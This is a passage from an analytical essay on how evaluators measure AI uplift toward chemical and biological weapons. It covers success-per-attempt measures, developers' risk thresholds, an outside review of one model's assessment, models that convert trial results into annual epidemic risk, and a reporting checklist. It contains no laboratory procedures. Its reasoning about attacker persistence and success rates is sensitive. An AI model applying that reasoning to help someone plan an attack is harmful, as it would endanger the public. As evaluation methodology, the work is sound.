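| 10% | 34% | 53% | 1.5 | 18 points |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 1.9 | 9 points |
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |

If failure has no consequences for attackers, AI only makes success come sooner. The more a failure sets them back, the more the result depends on success per attempt and the less on persistence.

Larger efforts may also need repeated output, which is the main reason to measure process reliability. But a group that needs ten successes may not need them in a row. If it can replace failures, it will need on average 200 attempts at a 5% success rate, 100 at 10% and about 11 at 90%. Success in every repeat is the right measure when failures can't be replaced.

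Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for different groups of users. In their view, lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can pool their skills. State-backed teams may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. For broad classes of actor, the measures might match up as follows:

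| Class of actor | Question | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| One person with little training | How many more people could succeed at least once? | Success within a budget |
| Organised group | How much output could a team produce? | A team's success per attempt, or process reliability if it can't replace failures |
| Well-resourced or state-backed team | Does AI save trained people time, or replace a specialist? | Time or cost per success, and process reliability |
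| Insider with training and access | What does AI add to existing skill? | Success within a budget among trained people |

Results for individuals don't show how a group would do. If 5% of people can do a task, five people chosen at random have a 23% chance of including at least one who can. Real groups choose their members and share advice, so an evaluator concerned about groups needs to test teams.

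### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as an example of such a background. The upper threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

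In April 2026, the CB-2 threshold still covered models that could "significantly help" such teams. Anthropic acknowledged that month that this wording, read literally, already applied to many models, and said it would probably revise it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

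Both statements can be true. Suppose teams succeed 10% of the time on their own, 30% with AI and 60% with a specialist. AI has tripled their success rate but is a poor substitute for the specialist. To test the new wording directly, evaluators would need to include teams that have a specialist. They could run a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide in advance how far the AI teams' success rate may fall below the specialist teams' before AI no longer counts as a substitute.

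OpenAI's main threshold, High, covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025, quoted by Anterola and colleagues). The baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that changes were under way in August, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the 2025 version in late October.

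Google DeepMind's threshold covers cases where uplift to actors with low to medium resources leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance of success, but the threshold includes no figure for either.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | Baseline | Probability of success | Number of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | None | None |
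| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | The best AI models of 2023 | None | None |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | None in the main wording | None | None |

If a risk threshold doesn't specify a probability of success, an evaluator can't tell how many people a model would have to help to reach it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The threshold also needs to specify a number of repeats so that evaluators can tell whether one success is enough.

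The fixed baselines keep a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose people succeed 5% of the time with 2021 tools, and each of four successive models adds five percentage points. The fourth model adds five points over its predecessor but 20 over the 2021 tools. An evaluator can't recreate the internet of 2021, but blocking AI tools for the control group, as Hong and colleagues did, comes close.

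OpenAI does set numerical marks for some of its tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. On one test of hazardous knowledge, OpenAI asked each question 32 times and scored the most frequent answer. The model scored 78.3% when refusals did not count as correct and 85.0% when they did. OpenAI's indicative mark for High is 80%, so the model reached it only when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure because safety training may hide what a model knows.

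The 80% threshold applies to a model's answers, and nobody has established how many people would succeed at laboratory work with a model that reaches it. Some newer tests have no threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having no indicative threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on a simulated laboratory test.

Developers often apply their thresholds as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it met the definition, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in that family as High too. Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 before it was sure. Under this approach, a small trial that finds no significant uplift isn't enough to treat a model as below the threshold, because the trial's confidence interval may still include a large effect.

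### Thresholds stated as multiples

A threshold stated as a multiple, like any risk ratio, is ambiguous without a baseline. Among 1,000 novices, a fivefold increase in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would add four successful people, while an increase from 15% to 75% would add 600. If everyone had the same chance on each attempt, three successes in three attempts would be almost impossible at 0.5% and would happen 42% of the time at 75%.

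Anthropic has used an uplift ratio of two as a warning sign in its trials with experts. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, both below two. These are ratios of average scores for written protocols, so no model could reach two if the control group averaged above 50%.

Anterola and colleagues want developers to adopt common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For biology, they outline a rule based on experts' estimates of each stage of an attack, which would be combined in many simulations. The rule would take effect if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, AI multiplied the chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two.

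They conclude that nobody could apply this rule yet. No single biological evaluation covers the whole process, has been validated across companies and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. The experts' estimates also can't be checked against past attacks, because there have been none of the relevant kind. The rule also needs a baseline, because it is stated as a multiple.

Their proposal for cyberattacks is closer to usable, and it shows why a threshold should include the number of attempts. A model would cross the threshold when the lower confidence bound on its rate of complete success is above zero. One success lifts an exact bound above zero, so a model with a 1% chance of success per run would cross the threshold about 10% of the time in ten runs and 63% of the time in 100. Anterola and colleagues therefore require developers to fix the number of runs in advance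 and report an interval. For two successes in ten runs, the interval is about 3% to 56%.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that it probably does not, but they thought the evidence was too limited for such an important decision.

Much of the evidence came from experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The reviewers estimate there may have been fewer than ten of these experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had judged the model unhelpful, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would disagree would be 63%.

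The reviewers also question a test in which people and the model worked on the same biological design problem. People had up to three hours, while the model had a limited budget of computing and text. The reviewers compared the cost of that budget with a researcher's pay and estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. More computing often improves a model's results on hard tasks, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic could check this by repeating the test with larger budgets and publishing the scores.

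The reviewers' most serious complaint is about independence. Anthropic gave outside organisations an early version of the model to assess some other risks, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. An outsider who reads only the published evidence can check the reasoning but can't tell whether Anthropic left out an important result. The reviewers want a third party to see the unpublished data and report its own conclusion.

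### Converting a trial result into an annual risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much a given trial result should change the risk of one kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The report comes from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. It divides people into biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, STEM graduates and everyone else, and uses six quantities:

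- the number of people in each group;
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

Righetti then supposes that a trial finds that AI enables ten more in every 100 STEM graduates to make a virus of a certain complexity, and that AI helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. The median estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

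GovAI's online summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The full report, which is probably the current version, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the median estimates of 11 outside reviewers and 0.15% and 1.0% as Righetti's own.

The ten-point rise among STEM graduates is only one of the changes in Righetti's AI scenario. The share of biologists who could make the virus also doubles, from 20% to 40%, and the share in the general population rises from 0.1% to 1%. STEM graduates and the general population also try at twice the rate. A trial that found a ten-point rise would not establish these other changes, so it would not by itself justify the full increase in risk.

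The model uses a risk difference, which avoids the ambiguity of a multiple. It also counts people who could succeed, so an evaluator would have to decide how many attempts each person may make. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the core tasks had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points. This rules out a ten-point rise for those tasks with the mid-2025 AI models tested, but not for newer models, harder work or people with more time.

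The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict both the trial's result and the risk that would follow from it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them.

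Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median answer was 0.3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.005% and 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical future trials. The median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%, if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, which is a fivefold uplift. It was 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The estimated risk rose by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten-point rise in success, so it followed the risk difference more closely than the risk ratio.

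The doubling may not be due to laboratory skill alone, because a forecaster who imagines a trial with fivefold uplift may also assume that AI has become more useful for other parts of an attack. On the other hand, the survey counts laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and better-equipped novices might do little to change the risk of those.

For a ten-point rise, Righetti's model adds about 0.85 percentage points of annual risk, roughly four times as much as the survey, although it covers a narrower kind of event. Part of the gap arises because the survey concerned simpler tasks and Righetti's scenario also assumes help with planning. Both conversions depend heavily on judgement. The survey's virologists predicted success rates of 30% and 40%, further from the actual results than the superforecasters' 8% and 16%. The groups were too small to establish that virologists are worse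 forecasters, but knowledge of the subject didn't guarantee a good prediction.

### Novices or experts first

Most published trials have tested novices. The main argument for continuing to test them is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but there would be only about an 18% chance that its 200,000 biologists with doctorates included even one.

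Critics reply that trained people will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, experts may have had it for years. People with scientific training have also carried out attacks, so novices are not the only people interested in such weapons. Anterola and colleagues add that novice trials provide little evidence about the upper thresholds, which concern expert teams.

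Righetti's figures support parts of both arguments. They imply that, among capable people, biologists with doctorates account for about half of expected attempts without AI and only about a tenth with it, before excluding anyone the authorities would stop. Experts matter more in judging the present risk, but a large increase in risk would come mostly from non-experts.

The claim that experts benefit first is plausible but poorly tested. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, AI improved experts' written answers more than students', but neither gain was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, while specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. If so, the people whom AI newly enables to do the work might mostly be those with some university training, which is also the group that CB-1 describes.

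Expert trials are harder to run. Experts are scarce, and one may be three years out of a doctorate while another has run a laboratory for 20 years, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. Many experts would also succeed without AI, so the trial may have to measure their speed or the quality of their work.

A crossover trial reduces the first two problems by comparing each expert with themselves. Everyone does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. Suppose AI saves four hours, experts' average times have a standard deviation of ten hours, and each expert's own times vary between tasks with a standard deviation of four hours. With separate groups, evaluators would need about 230 experts for an 80% chance of detecting the saving, compared with about 18 in a crossover trial.

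This works only if the two tasks are equally hard and people don't carry over what they learned from AI to the task they do without it. It would suit short pieces of work better than projects that take months. Since novice and expert trials inform different thresholds, it may be most practical to run small expert trials often as an early warning and large novice trials less often.

### A reporting checklist

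A reader can judge an uplift figure against a threshold or use it in a risk model only if the evaluators report how they measured it. Hong and colleagues report most of the items below, but not a full record of attempts and repeats after a success. The last column describes an invented trial of an unnamed, harmless process.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who took part and what each group could use | 80 novices with AI and the internet, and 80 with the internet and no AI |
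| Baseline | The number and percentage who succeeded without AI | 16 of 80 (20%), compared with 28 of 80 (35%) with AI |
| Attempts allowed | The limit on attempts and time, and the rule for abandoned attempts | Up to ten in six weeks; abandoned attempts count as failures |
| Successes and failures per person | Every attempt in order, including those by people who never succeeded | 16 first successes in 610 attempts without AI, and 28 in 540 with it; full records published |
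| Repeats | How many times people repeated the task after succeeding, and how many succeeded every time | Three repeats each; 6 of 80 succeeded in all three without AI, and 8 of 80 with it |
| Interval | The uncertainty in each difference between the groups | First success: 15 points (95% interval 1 to 28). All three repeats: 2.5 points (−7 to 12) |
| Model date | The exact model version, and when participants used it | One named version throughout, used in March and April 2026 |
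| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off, and how often the model refused | Off; the model refused 1% of requests |
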